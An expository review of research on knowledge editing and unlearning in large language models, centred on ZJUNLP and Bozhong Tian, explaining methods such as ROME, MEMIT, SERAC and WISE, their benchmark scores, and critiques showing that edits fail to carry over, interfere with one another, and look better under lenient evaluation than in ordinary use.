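# Critiques of Knowledge Editing and Unlearning as Safety Tools: The Work of Bozhong Tian and ZJUNLP

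## What Tian and his co-authors claimed for editing and unlearning

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn facts during training and store them in their weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text a model produces. Some of those facts are wrong from the start, others go out of date, and a few, such as somebody's home address, should never have been included. Retraining on cleaner data would fix all of this but is very expensive. Knowledge editing (called "model editing" in many papers) is a cheaper alternative, meant to change a trained model's output about a chosen fact or behaviour without retraining the model or affecting its other output. Unlearning, a closely related method, changes a trained model so that it no longer produces specified knowledge.

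Bozhong Tian has worked on both knowledge editing and unlearning, mostly with ZJUNLP, the language-processing group at Zhejiang University. He was third author of *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which compared the main editing methods under uniform conditions. He also co-wrote the group's software, described in *EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which puts the competing methods behind one interface. A user supplies a prompt ("The president of the US is"), a new answer ("Joe Biden") and the name of a method, and gets back an edited model with its scores. Tian was first author of the group's 2024 paper on unlearning, *To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024).

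*A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey with its own benchmark, is the programme's broadest statement. Tian is one of its five equal contributors. According to the contributions statement, those five "initiated and organized the research", and Tian also helped build the benchmark and run experiments, but others drafted the text. Ningyu Zhang wrote the introduction and conclusion, Yunzhi Yao the chapters on methods and applications, and Yao and Zekun Xi the experimental chapters. The study's strongest safety claim therefore comes from a chapter that Yao drafted, and its strongest doubt from one that Zhang drafted. Tian's 2026 paper, *PRISM-MCTS* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), written at Tencent, covers a different topic and proposes a more efficient way of searching through chains of reasoning steps.

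### What counts as a good edit

An edit starts from a question $x_e$ and the answer $y_e$ that the editor wants. Yao and colleagues call the set of inputs that the edit ought to affect its editing scope, $I$, and everything unrelated is out of scope, $O$. If $f_\theta$ is the original model, the edited model $f_{\theta_e}$ should satisfy

$$f_{\theta_e}(x)=y_e \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in } I, \qquad f_{\theta_e}(x)=f_\theta(x) \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in } O$$

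In one of their examples, the model is asked "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?" and answers "Trinity College". The edit is meant to change the answer to "University of Michigan". They then grade the result on four measures.

Reliability is the share of edited questions to which the model gives the new answer, so in this example it depends on that exact question. Generalization is the share of reworded versions, such as "Where did Watts Humphrey go to university?", that get the new answer. Locality is the share of answers to unrelated questions, such as where some other person studied, that the edit leaves unchanged. Because these answers are compared with the old model's, a wrong answer that stays the same still raises the score. Portability is the share of questions following from the edited fact that the model answers in line with the edit. For example, when asked which city Humphrey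 lived in as a student, the model should now say Ann Arbor instead of Dublin.

The formula doesn't fit portability well because it returns $y_e$ for every in-scope input, and "University of Michigan" is the wrong answer to a question about a city. Yao and colleagues therefore built a separate set of such questions, each with its own correct answer, and most methods did far worse on it.

Zhang and colleagues later merged reliability and generalization into a single score, "edit success". They also widened the definition of editing to include inserting, modifying and erasing facts, the last of which overlaps with unlearning.

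### Three families of method

The most cautious way to edit a model is to leave its weights unchanged. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, a wrapper that does this with three parts: a stored list of edits, a classifier, and a small second language model. When a question $x'$ arrives, the classifier estimates for each stored edit the probability that the question falls within its scope. If the highest probability, $\beta$, is at least 0.5, the second model answers, with the matching edit placed in front of the question. Otherwise, the question goes to the original model. A question about Humphrey's university would thus go to the second model and a question about the weather to the original. The small model's ability limits the quality of in-scope answers. In the 2023 comparison, the small model had about 162 million parameters and the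 original had six billion.

A second family adds parameters or fine-tunes a few of the existing ones. T-Patcher, for instance, adds one neuron for each mistake to the last feed-forward layer. FT-M adds nothing; it retrains a single existing layer on the new answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer with words $y_1,\dots,y_n$, it adjusts that layer to reduce

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

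which is the ordinary training objective, with the words of the prompt left out of the sum. An older variant, FT-L, retrains the same layer but tries to raise the probability of all the answer's words at once, from the last position of the prompt. This looks like a technicality. It turns out to matter a good deal for the scores.

The third family, locate-then-edit, rests on a theory of where facts are. A transformer, the architecture of nearly all these models, alternates attention layers, which move information between words, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. A feed-forward layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $f$, and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

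$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=f(xK^{\top})\,V=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m=f(xK^{\top})$$

Mor Geva and colleagues conjectured in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) that each key vector in $K$ responds to some pattern in the text and the matching value vector in $V$ represents the words likely to follow it, which makes the layer a kind of lookup table. The idea has lasted, though *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still introduces it as "one interpretation".

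Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the layers involved in recalling a fact by running a model three times on the same sentence. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the subject's name, which made the right answer less probable. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its value from the first run, then measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last word-piece of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward layers contributed most of the effect at that position, with a peak of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

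Their editing method, ROME, treats the second matrix of one such middle layer, $W$, as the store. It first computes a key $k_*$ for the subject, by averaging the layer's internal activity on "Watts Humphrey" after some 50 random openings. It then searches, with the weights frozen, for a value $v_*$ which, put in place of the layer's output, makes the model say "University of Michigan". A penalty term discourages values that change how the model completes "Watts Humphrey is a". The last step is to write the pair into $W$ while disturbing the old keys $K$ and values $V$ as little as possible, a least-squares problem with one hard constraint:

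$$\text{minimize } \lVert \hat W K - V\rVert \ \text{ such that } \ \hat W k_* = v_*$$

It has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $C=KK^{\top}$ summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and the method estimates it from a sample of Wikipedia. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ cancels the fraction and gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output shifts by $\Lambda$ times $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$, which the solution keeps small on average but does not make zero. No term in the objective refers to Ann Arbor, so if the city changes too, the rest of the network causes that change.

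MEMIT extends this to many facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, dropped the hard constraint and minimised the squared error over old and new associations together. With the new keys and values stacked as matrices $K_1$ and $M_1$, the change to the old weights $W_0$ is

$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}\,(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1},\qquad R=M_1-W_0K_1$$

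$R$ is the difference between the new values and what the old weights produce. $C_0$ is again an estimate from ordinary text, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ (typically 15,000) that sets how strongly the update preserves old associations. The method also spreads the edit over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in the model GPT-J), each of which closes part of the remaining gap. The derivation assumes that pretraining left the weights at the least-squares optimum for everything the layer stores, which nobody can check directly. MEMIT is nonetheless still the standard example of its family, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it that way.

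### The scores that made editing look ready

Yao and colleagues ran these methods on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, using two question sets. ZsRE contains factual questions with machine-generated rewordings. CounterFact, which is harder, tests whether the model can be edited to adopt false statements to which it initially assigns a low probability. All figures are percentages.

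| Method | ZsRE: reliability | ZsRE: generalization | ZsRE: locality | CounterFact: reliability | CounterFact: generalization | CounterFact: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 54.70 | 49.20 | 37.24 | 99.90 | 97.53 | 1.02 |
| SERAC | 90.16 | 89.96 | 99.90 | 99.78 | 99.41 | 98.89 |
| ROME | 99.18 | 94.90 | 99.19 | 99.80 | 86.63 | 93.61 |
| MEMIT | 99.23 | 87.16 | 99.62 | 99.90 | 73.13 | 97.17 |

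Editing also seemed to work at scale. MEMIT's inventors had written 10,000 ZsRE facts into GPT-J in one batch, after which the model gave the new answer for 96.7% of the facts and 89.7% of the paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before the edits.

The scores in the table come from an easy test. Yao and colleagues explain that, by default, they make one edit, score the model, and undo the edit before making the next. The scores also did not carry over to every model. ROME reached 99.34% reliability on ZsRE with GPT-NeoX-20B, but with OPT-13B it reached only 22.23%, and MEMIT 7.95%. Both methods need to invert a matrix, and in OPT-13B the matrix had no inverse.

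From similar tests on Llama 2, Meta's open model, Wang and colleagues concluded more broadly that editing beats traditional fine-tuning on reliability and generalization. Their fine-tuning baseline, FT-L, scored 56.94% on reliability, while ROME scored 92.45%. In the 2024 study, however, Zhang and colleagues tested the chat version of Llama 2 on ZsRE and found an edit success of 53.93% for FT-L, 96.77% for ROME and 99.98% for FT-M, which trains the same layer as FT-L but with the usual objective. They judged FT-M the best method overall. Much of editing's early lead over fine-tuning therefore came from FT-L's unusual training objective.

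ROME's locality on ZsRE was also only 53.67% in that study, about half the figure in the 2023 table. The group had used a different model and replaced the old unrelated questions with new ones. But ROME had scored 99.63% on Llama 2 in the EasyEdit tests, so the new questions probably explain much of the drop.

### The safety claims, and the doubts beside them

In 2023 the case for editing as a safety tool was only a hope, expressed in a few sentences. Yao and colleagues said it was vital to erase harmful and private information and thought that editing "could help". They also warned that malicious editing could make a model produce harmful output.

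A year later, Zhang and colleagues had larger ambitions. They present editing as a way to correct errors, and describe erasure as pivotal for removing biases and "noxious knowledge" and for stopping models from repeating private data. They compare six techniques, including unlearning and fine-tuning, and credit only editing with precise control.

In their chapter on applications, they are more careful than in their headline claims. On toxicity, they describe work that suppresses harmful words inside feed-forward layers, but point out that a model without such words may also lose the ability to say "Do not create bombs". They want to edit at the level of concepts, which could "permanently eliminate" harmful ones, but cannot yet do so. They cite methods that reduce gender bias on standard tests, but expect biases rooted in the training data to be harder to shift. For privacy, they describe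 a method that finds neurons associated with personal data and sets their activity to zero, and they ask for techniques that can clean a model "effectively and verifiably".

In their privacy experiment, Tian and his co-authors counted an erasure as successful if the model answered "I don't know" to a question such as where John Smith lives. ROME succeeded 85% of the time, but it also changed about half of the answers that should have stayed the same. SERAC preserved those answers but erased nothing. They concluded that current editing methods cannot handle the task properly.

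Tian and colleagues put the case for unlearning more strongly, calling the removal of sensitive knowledge "imperative" for a model's safety and integrity. Their complaint about earlier methods is bluntness. A model should have nothing to offer on where J.K. Rowling lives, but it should still be able to name her best-known work. They use copyright and privacy law to divide what a model holds about a person or book into an Unlearn Scope $U$, which it should forget, and a Retention Scope $R$, which it should keep:

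$$\mathcal{M}_{\theta'}(x)=\begin{cases} y'_u & \text{if } x\in U\\ \mathcal{M}_{\theta}(x) & \text{if } x\in R, \text{ or in neither}\end{cases}$$

Here $y'_u$ is a harmless reply. Like the definition of editing, this definition of unlearning covers only inputs and outputs, so a model that kept Rowling's address in its weights but never printed it would satisfy the formula. Tian and his co-authors reported that existing methods often erased too much, and they proposed MemFlex to erase more selectively.

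One claim in the 2024 study does go beyond outputs. Zhang and colleagues say that changes written into the weights "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to the model's weights". This is right in the narrow sense that ROME leaves no original model behind, whereas anyone who has the files of a SERAC-edited model can delete the wrapper and run the original. But the claim is broader than that, and none of the study's experiments tests whether someone with the edited weights could recover an old fact. Nearly the same wording appears in the applications chapter, about erasing concepts from image generators, which are a different kind of model.

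The mathematics is also a problem for the claim. ROME requires access to the weights, so a user who has that access can compute a new key and value and write "Trinity College" back in, but only if they already know the old answer. An attacker looking for a stranger's home address doesn't know it, so their success depends on whether the edited weights still contain traces of it.

In the same paragraph, however, the authors write that "the side effects are not under control", because nobody understands the mechanism well enough, and they call direct weight editing a "premature research area". When they analysed the locating step, they traced three facts about the Japanese pop group SMAP, one of them unrelated to the other two, and the tracing pointed to roughly the same layers for all three. They concluded that the tracing seemed to find the subject rather than the fact.

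The strongest doubts appear in the conclusion, which Zhang drafted. Current methods may only change the probabilities of certain outputs, or the replies to particular prompts, and it is unclear whether such changes "truly constitute successful or useful edits". Zhang compares tracking an edit's effects to neurosurgery and suggests that editing may be better suited to narrow, task-specific uses. According to the study, making models responsible in general will probably require combining editing with stronger security measures, more openness and stronger accountability.

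## Controlled experiments on the consequences of one edit and of many

A few months before the 2024 study appeared, Pinter and Elhadad (2023) argued in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon* that editing is the wrong goal, however well any particular method performs. They object that facts are connected. If an edit adds the fact that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, the model's output must also reflect that Jack is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. They point to older work on symbolic belief systems, where restoring consistency after a change can be NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast procedure that works in every case. They conclude that editing will keep a model only roughly consistent and will most likely miss facts that rarely appear in text.

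Pinter and Elhadad also object that there are too many facts to edit. Wikidata, a public database of facts, had over 100 million entries when they wrote, and the world changes daily. An editor who picks only the important facts brings their own bias into the model. Obscure facts are especially at risk, because edits to other facts can change them and nobody thinks to check them afterwards. Pinter and Elhadad would rather keep facts in a database that the model consults before answering, so that correcting a fact only requires updating the database. They admit that this doesn't fix everything, since GPT-3 often still gave the outdated answer when it was given up-to-date documents. They would still use editing to study how models work and to check their robustness.

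The quantity argument is a strong objection to keeping a whole model current by editing, but a much weaker one to removing a single home address. NP-hardness also describes the worst case, and most single facts have few consequences. But the point about connected facts applies even to a single edit, and experiments can test it.

In their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues answer Pinter and Elhadad only on a side issue. They write that the randomness of language models is also a source of creativity, and that editing is therefore "still worth exploring". Pinter and Elhadad had already granted that randomness helps with creative work, but their complaint was about factual work. Zhang and colleagues give a better reply earlier in the 2024 study, where they note that retrieved text often contains irrelevant material that misleads the model, and that retrieval gives no fine control over which information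 changes, though neither reply addresses consistency.

### One edit and the facts around it

The experiments on this question all share a basic design. Researchers ask a model a fixed list of questions, change one fact in the model, and ask the same questions again. Since nothing else has changed, they can attribute a difference in the answers to the edit. But they choose both the facts and the questions, so the scores don't measure how an edited model would perform in use.

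In their portability test, Yao and colleagues first checked that the model already knew the fact linking the edit to the question. For example, they checked that it knew the University of Michigan is in Ann Arbor before asking the edited model which city Watts Humphrey lived in as a student. A wrong answer therefore means that the model failed to combine two things it could state separately. They also replaced the subject's name with an alias or synonym, and asked some questions in reverse, giving the new answer and asking for the subject.

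The results for GPT-J, in percent, are below. The IKE method puts the new fact and some worked examples before the question, without changing the model's weights.

| Method | Reliability (ZsRE) | Subject renamed | Relation reversed | One-step inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 54.70 | 72.96 | 8.05 | 1.34 |
| SERAC | 90.16 | 17.79 | 1.30 | 5.53 |
| T-Patcher | 97.12 | 96.65 | 33.62 | 3.10 |
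| ROME | 99.18 | 37.42 | 46.42 | 50.91 |
| MEMIT | 99.23 | 27.73 | 47.67 | 52.74 |
| IKE | 99.96 | 88.77 | 92.96 | 55.38 |

SERAC's design readily explains its collapse. Its classifier has to identify a question about a city as within the scope of an edit about a university, and its small second model then has to have learned where the university is. ROME does better on inferences than one might expect, given that its objective doesn't include them. It scores much worse with renamed subjects, probably because it computes its key from one particular form of the subject's name.

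That last figure may depend heavily on the choice of questions, however. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, also tested aliases, and ROME never scored below 86.8%. They counted only successful edits, and only test questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. This excludes aliases the model never connected with the person. So ROME's edits probably carry over to names the model knows well, and the 37.42% partly reflects aliases it didn't know.

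Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, RippleEdits, is the most thorough test of this kind. It has 4,000 edits: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects, and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. Each comes with around 20 or more questions, generated from Wikidata using hand-written logical rules. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Prince should also become that person's sibling. The question "what is the profession of Prince's sibling?" should have an additional right answer, and so should a question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records. Prince's existing siblings and his mother should stay the same.

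In GPT-J, ROME's score on the logical consequences of an edit (for example, that a person's new sibling also has that person as a sibling) was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues attribute the gap to popular subjects having more related facts that must change with the edit. The facts people ask about most may therefore be the hardest to change coherently.

Editing also changed facts that should have stayed the same. On popular subjects, GPT-J edited with ROME kept only 22.3% of its previously correct answers about the subject's other attributes (for Prince, an example would be who his mother was). ROME kept 78.94% on a similar test by Yao and colleagues, but their questions and scoring were different. When they placed the edited sentence in front of an unrelated question, ROME's locality fell to 50.35%, because the model tended to repeat the new answer.

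When an edit's ripple effects fail, the model usually doesn't give its original answer. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures for each of several combinations of model and method. After a ROME edit to the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, 20.5% of the failures were the original answer, 45% were evasive answers ("unknown", "a mystery"), and 34.5% were wrong names or unrelated text. All of these are a problem for someone correcting facts, but an evasive answer may be what someone suppressing a fact wants.

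The best method in the benchmark left the model's weights unchanged. Cohen and colleagues simply put the new fact before the question, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". With LLaMA, this averaged 81% to 83% on the three sets of edits, compared with 49% to 61% for ROME. The result seems to offer only limited support for Pinter and Elhadad, who wanted facts kept outside the weights, because the testers left failed edits out of the scores and supplied the right fact with every question. In practice, a retrieval system would have to find that fact. When Zhang and colleagues tried the same prompt on ZsRE without excluding failed edits, the model gave the new answer only 66.01% of the time and kept just 23.14% of its unrelated answers.

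*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) later tested whether an edited model treats the new fact as true. After an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, for example, the model must judge whether the statement "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a more recent model, accuracy on these judgements differed significantly from the ordinary edit scores. The test is clever because the correct reply does not contain the word that the edit trained the model to produce. The result gives some support to the concern in the 2024 study's conclusion that edits may only alter replies to particular prompts.

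Tian's colleagues at ZJUNLP responded to the reasoning failures with CaKE (2025), whose first author is Yunzhi Yao. Its premise is that when an edit changes only one or a few layers, the pathways the model uses for multi-step reasoning can't access the new fact. CaKE therefore trains the model on tasks in which the new fact is one step towards an answer. For Humphrey, these would be questions about something else that depends on his university, whereas ROME optimises only the sentence about the university. This is a sensible repair, but somebody has to think of suitable tasks for each edit, and training on some consequences doesn't guarantee that the model will get the others right.

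### Edits that interfere with each other

A second edit can also clash with the first. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a ZJUNLP paper that Tian did not co-author, studied this problem. In its example, an editor changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, then changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. When asked whose husband Jacques is, the model should follow the later edit and answer Maurice. The paper calls it "knowledge conflict" when the earlier edit persists.

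They measured how far the second edit reduced the probability of the outdated fact. If $p_1$ is that probability after the first edit and $p_2$ after the second, the reduction is

$$\frac{p_1-p_2}{p_1}$$

When both edits concerned the same subject and relation, ROME reduced the outdated fact's probability in GPT-J by 94.25%. When the second edit stated the relation from the other direction, as with Marie and Jacques, the reduction was only 0.06%. ROME stores the first edit under Marie and the second under Jacques, so the second leaves the first unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the probability by 97.20% in this reversed case.

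Fine-tuning did worse in a different set-up, though. The editor changed the language of *Hamlet* from English to French, then changed Shakespeare's language from French to German. These edits are connected by the fact that *Hamlet* is a notable work of Shakespeare's, which neither edit is meant to change. The second edit reduced the probability of that fact by 89.97% under fine-tuning and 81.02% under ROME. Losing the fact would remove the contradiction between the edits, but the experiment doesn't show whether that is why its probability fell.

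Li and colleagues also tried undoing an edit by making the opposite one. They chose questions with several right answers, such as which awards a person has won, replaced one right answer with something else, and then edited it back. This didn't fully restore the model. In GPT-J edited with ROME, between 67% and 79% of the other right answers were less probable than before the two edits, depending on how similar the replacement was to the true answers. They call this "knowledge distortion". The measure counts any fall in probability, however slight, so it doesn't mean that the model had lost these answers.

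Their remedy was to write several correct answers into the model at once. With MEMIT, this reduced the figure from 57% to 2.5% on the easier questions and from 72% to 3.8% on the harder ones. However, edit success on the harder questions fell considerably, from 99.72% to 80.34%, and whoever makes the edit has to know the other correct answers in advance.

For conflicts, Li and colleagues suggested checking new edits against logical rules or a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. OneEdit (2024), a system that Tian co-wrote, compares each request with a knowledge graph and rolls back any earlier edits that the request contradicts before making the new one. It stores the weight changes from each edit, so it can remove them directly instead of relying on an opposite edit to cancel them. This handles the Marie and Jacques problem well if the graph contains the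 relation and a rule for reversing it. OneEdit can't detect a conflict with something that exists only in the model's weights.

### Hundreds and thousands of edits

A developer who relied on editing would want to make many corrections to the same model. In Yao and colleagues' tests of sequential editing, ROME maintained its performance through 10 edits but had degraded by 100. MEMIT also declined over 100 edits, but less steeply. MEND, which trains a helper network to turn ordinary fine-tuning gradients into weight changes, was already much worse at 10. SERAC and T-Patcher, which leave the original weights unchanged, were generally stable.

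Zhang and colleagues then tested general abilities. After five edits, the chat version of Llama 2 scored about the same as before on most of six standard tests. On TriviaQA, for instance, its score went from 45.39 to 45.19 with ROME, although FT-L lowered it to 34.60. This is reassuring, but five edits is very few, and one of the six tests, MMLU, looks unable to detect damage. The unedited model scored 6.87 on its four-option questions, where guessing would give about 25. Presumably something was wrong with how the model's answers were collected.

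In the same study, the group made up to 1,000 edits, drawn from a mix of three datasets. FT-L, ROME and AdaLoRA (which trains small added matrices) all showed "a dramatic drop in all evaluation metrics". AdaLoRA was the most robust, but it was stable for only about 100 edits.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons. Methods of this kind keep changing the same place, whatever the fact, and they rely on calculations made for the original model, which no longer exists after the first few edits. The formula for ROME shows how the first of these works. After $n$ edits to one matrix, with subject keys $k_1,\dots,k_n$, the weights are

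$$W_n = W_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Lambda_i\,(C^{-1}k_i)^{\top}$$

and the layer's output for some unrelated key $k$ has moved by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Lambda_i\,(C^{-1}k_i)^{\top}k$$

Each term is small, so a single edit looks harmless, but the terms add up. If they point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel and the total grows roughly with $\sqrt{n}$; if they point the same way, it grows with $n$. Later edits also degrade earlier ones. ROME guarantees the right output for $k_i$ at the moment of edit $i$, but it does not constrain later edits to preserve that output.

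This also explains why MEMIT could write thousands of facts in one batch but still perform poorly when edits were made in sequence. It solves for all the facts in a batch together, accounting for how they affect one another, but computes each new solution in a sequence without accounting for the earlier edits. The second reason, outdated calculations, matters most for MEND, whose helper network was trained on the gradients of the original model.

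Work from outside the group confirmed the pattern. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that most methods preserve a model's general abilities for only a few dozen edits. After 10,000, the edited models produced empty or random output. Scores on safety tests also fell after dozens of edits, even though the edits were to facts, so someone who edits a model to make it safer could weaken the safety training it already has. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report drastic failure after 1,000 edits, under conditions closer to ordinary use.

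The group's own solution was to stop accumulating changes in the original weights. Zhang and colleagues recommend a system called RASE, which stores the weight change for each edit separately and retrieves the relevant one for each question. WISE (2024), by Tian's colleagues and others, copies part of one feed-forward layer into a "side memory" and makes all edits to the copy. For each question, a routing rule selects the copy or the original based on the layer's activity. To limit interference within the side memory, WISE writes different groups of edits to different subsets of its parameters and then merges them. Like SERAC, WISE depends on its router, and anyone who has the files can bypass the edits, so it is useless for erasing information, though it works for corrections.

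AlphaEdit went back to changing the original weights, with a stricter rule. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the method projects each change into the "null space" of the knowledge it wants to preserve. If $K_0$ holds the keys of that knowledge, the projected change $\Delta'$ satisfies

$$\Delta' K_0=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad (W+\Delta')K_0=WK_0$$

ROME and MEMIT keep the disturbance to old keys small only on average, whereas AlphaEdit removes it for every key in $K_0$. In practice $K_0$ has to come from a sample of text, so the protection is only as broad as the sample. *Reflection on Knowledge Editing*, an undated essay that calls AlphaEdit the most popular method, reports that AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 91.13% of reworded questions after sequential editing of Llama 3 8B. The essay still describes the edited model's output in real-world use as unsatisfactory.

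More recent editors last much longer than anything in the 2023 and 2024 tests. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, ran two of them, UltraEdit and RLEdit, through 20,000 edits on Llama 3 8B Instruct, in 200 steps. They noticed that the durable editors share a component, which they call lifelong normalization. For each edit, the editor takes the layer's input and the gradient at its output, joins them into one vector $z$, and rescales it:

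$$\tilde z=\frac{z-m}{\sigma}$$

Here $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all the edits so far, which the editor updates as it goes. When Ma and colleagues removed this step, performance collapsed immediately.

Ma and colleagues' most surprising finding was that edits in the second half of the sequence worked better when the editor had already made the first half than when it started halfway. The early edits give the editor a good estimate of what gradients on this model look like, which helps it choose the right size for later changes. They prove that good estimates, combined with a regression that penalises large changes, make successive updates nearly orthogonal and keep their size bounded, so the terms in the sum above stop reinforcing one another. They then built an editor, StableEdit, that begins with some practice edits to get the estimates right.

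The proof assumes that the gradient statistics drift less and less as editing continues. Nobody can observe this directly, though the running estimates behaved that way in the tests. The assumption is somewhat circular, since small updates keep the drift small and small drift keeps the updates small, which the authors themselves call a self-reinforcing loop. Still, collapse by 1,000 edits is no longer a fair description of the field. There has been less progress on the older complaint that edits don't carry over to connected facts. Ma and colleagues define a successful edit by the new answer, its rewordings and the preservation of unrelated behaviour, so an editor could meet their standard 20,000 times and the model could still give Dublin as the place where Watts Humphrey studied.

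## Tests that imitate ordinary use of an edited model

All the scores so far depend on how researchers get answers from the edited model and how they mark them. A chatbot user types a question, often with instructions around it, and reads everything the model writes until it stops. Yang and colleagues, who reported the failures after 1,000 edits, showed that researchers had mostly been running an easier test, and they name Yao and colleagues' 2023 comparison and the WISE paper as examples. They then used ZJUNLP's EasyEdit software to retest six editing methods under conditions closer to a user's.

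Their question set, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three existing collections: Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google), TriviaQA (from trivia websites) and SimpleQA (short factual questions from OpenAI). They edited each model only on questions it had got wrong, which left 12,715 for the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Each edit started from the original model, so edits couldn't interfere with one another. On average, the edited model answered 38.5% of the questions correctly.

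In their abstract, Yang and colleagues compare this with a "previously reported" 96.8%. When they score the same six methods the old way, on the same questions and model, the average is also 96.8%. Only the test differs, so the comparison is fairer than the wording suggests. The average across three models fell similarly on the older question sets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

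### What made the old test easier

The old test gives the model only the question, worded exactly as in the edit. Yang and colleagues put a short instruction before it ("Please answer the question"), as many applications do in some form.

The old test also uses teacher forcing. A language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on the ones before it. Under teacher forcing, the tester feeds the model the correct earlier words of the answer, whatever the model would have written itself. For a question $x$ and a right answer $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the score is the share of positions at which the model's most probable next word is the right one:

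$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{w}P(w\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})=y_t\Big]$$

In ordinary use, the model's own earlier words take the place of $y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}$, so one mistake can lead to others.

Suppose an edit fails to change a model's answer from "Trinity College" to "University of Michigan". The tester replaces the wrong first word, "Trinity", with "University", and the model then correctly predicts "of", which is very easy to guess. Given "University of", the model might continue with "Dublin" and score one out of three, or with "Michigan" and score two out of three if the edit has made that name slightly more likely than others, but a user would have read "Trinity College" in both cases.

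Partial credit inflates scores even without teacher forcing. A model that freely writes "University of Dublin" gets two of the three words right, so its wrong answer scores 67%. Yang and colleagues instead had another model, GPT-4o-mini, mark each answer right or wrong.

The last difference is when the model's answer ends. The old test cuts it off at the length of the right answer, whereas in ordinary use the model continues until it produces a stop token. When Yang and colleagues asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave the right name, Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, and then kept repeating it. Another answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", where the right answer was "April 1st".

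They removed these advantages one after another to measure the effect of each, testing Llama 3 8B on 3,000 questions from QAEdit. The table gives the scores as percentages. GRACE leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores each edit as an entry in a lookup table of the model's internal states.

| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
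| With an instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Also without teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Also with a judge instead of partial credit | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Also without cutting the answer | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

ROME's score falls by 5.5 points when the prompt includes an instruction, 7.9 when teacher forcing is removed, 6.8 when a judge grades the answers, and 22.7 when the output runs to its natural stopping point. Yang and colleagues blame teacher forcing most. For ROME, that is right only if teacher forcing includes the fixed answer length. They treat it that way because a model given the correct words one by one can't continue past the end of the answer.

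How much it matters that a model keeps writing after its answer depends on what the edit is for. When the model was given only the question, without teacher forcing, the judge accepted 95.4% of ROME's answers if the testers cut them to the right length, but only 47.8% if they didn't. The model nearly always gave the new fact first, then spoiled the answer by continuing. A better stopping rule might rescue many of these edits, and Yang and colleagues suggest one that uses the model's uncertainty about the next word. Until someone builds it, users will still see nonsense after the answer, like the text about April 2nd.

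WISE, ZJUNLP's remedy for accumulating damage, scored well below simple fine-tuning. Even after a single edit, it gave acceptable answers to between 2.4% and 21.6% of the QAEdit questions, depending on the model. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to false statements that follow the right answer. FT-M, the simple fine-tuning method rated best overall in the 2024 study, scored 56% to 61%. Some methods did well on CounterFact even under the stricter test. With Llama 3 8B, FT-M scored 91.6% and ROME 87.7%.

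### Whether the group's own figures are affected

Yang and colleagues say explicitly that they are describing the procedure used in the 2023 comparison. They also found teacher forcing in the public code for ROME and IKE, from which later projects inherited it, and in EasyEdit as of February 2025.

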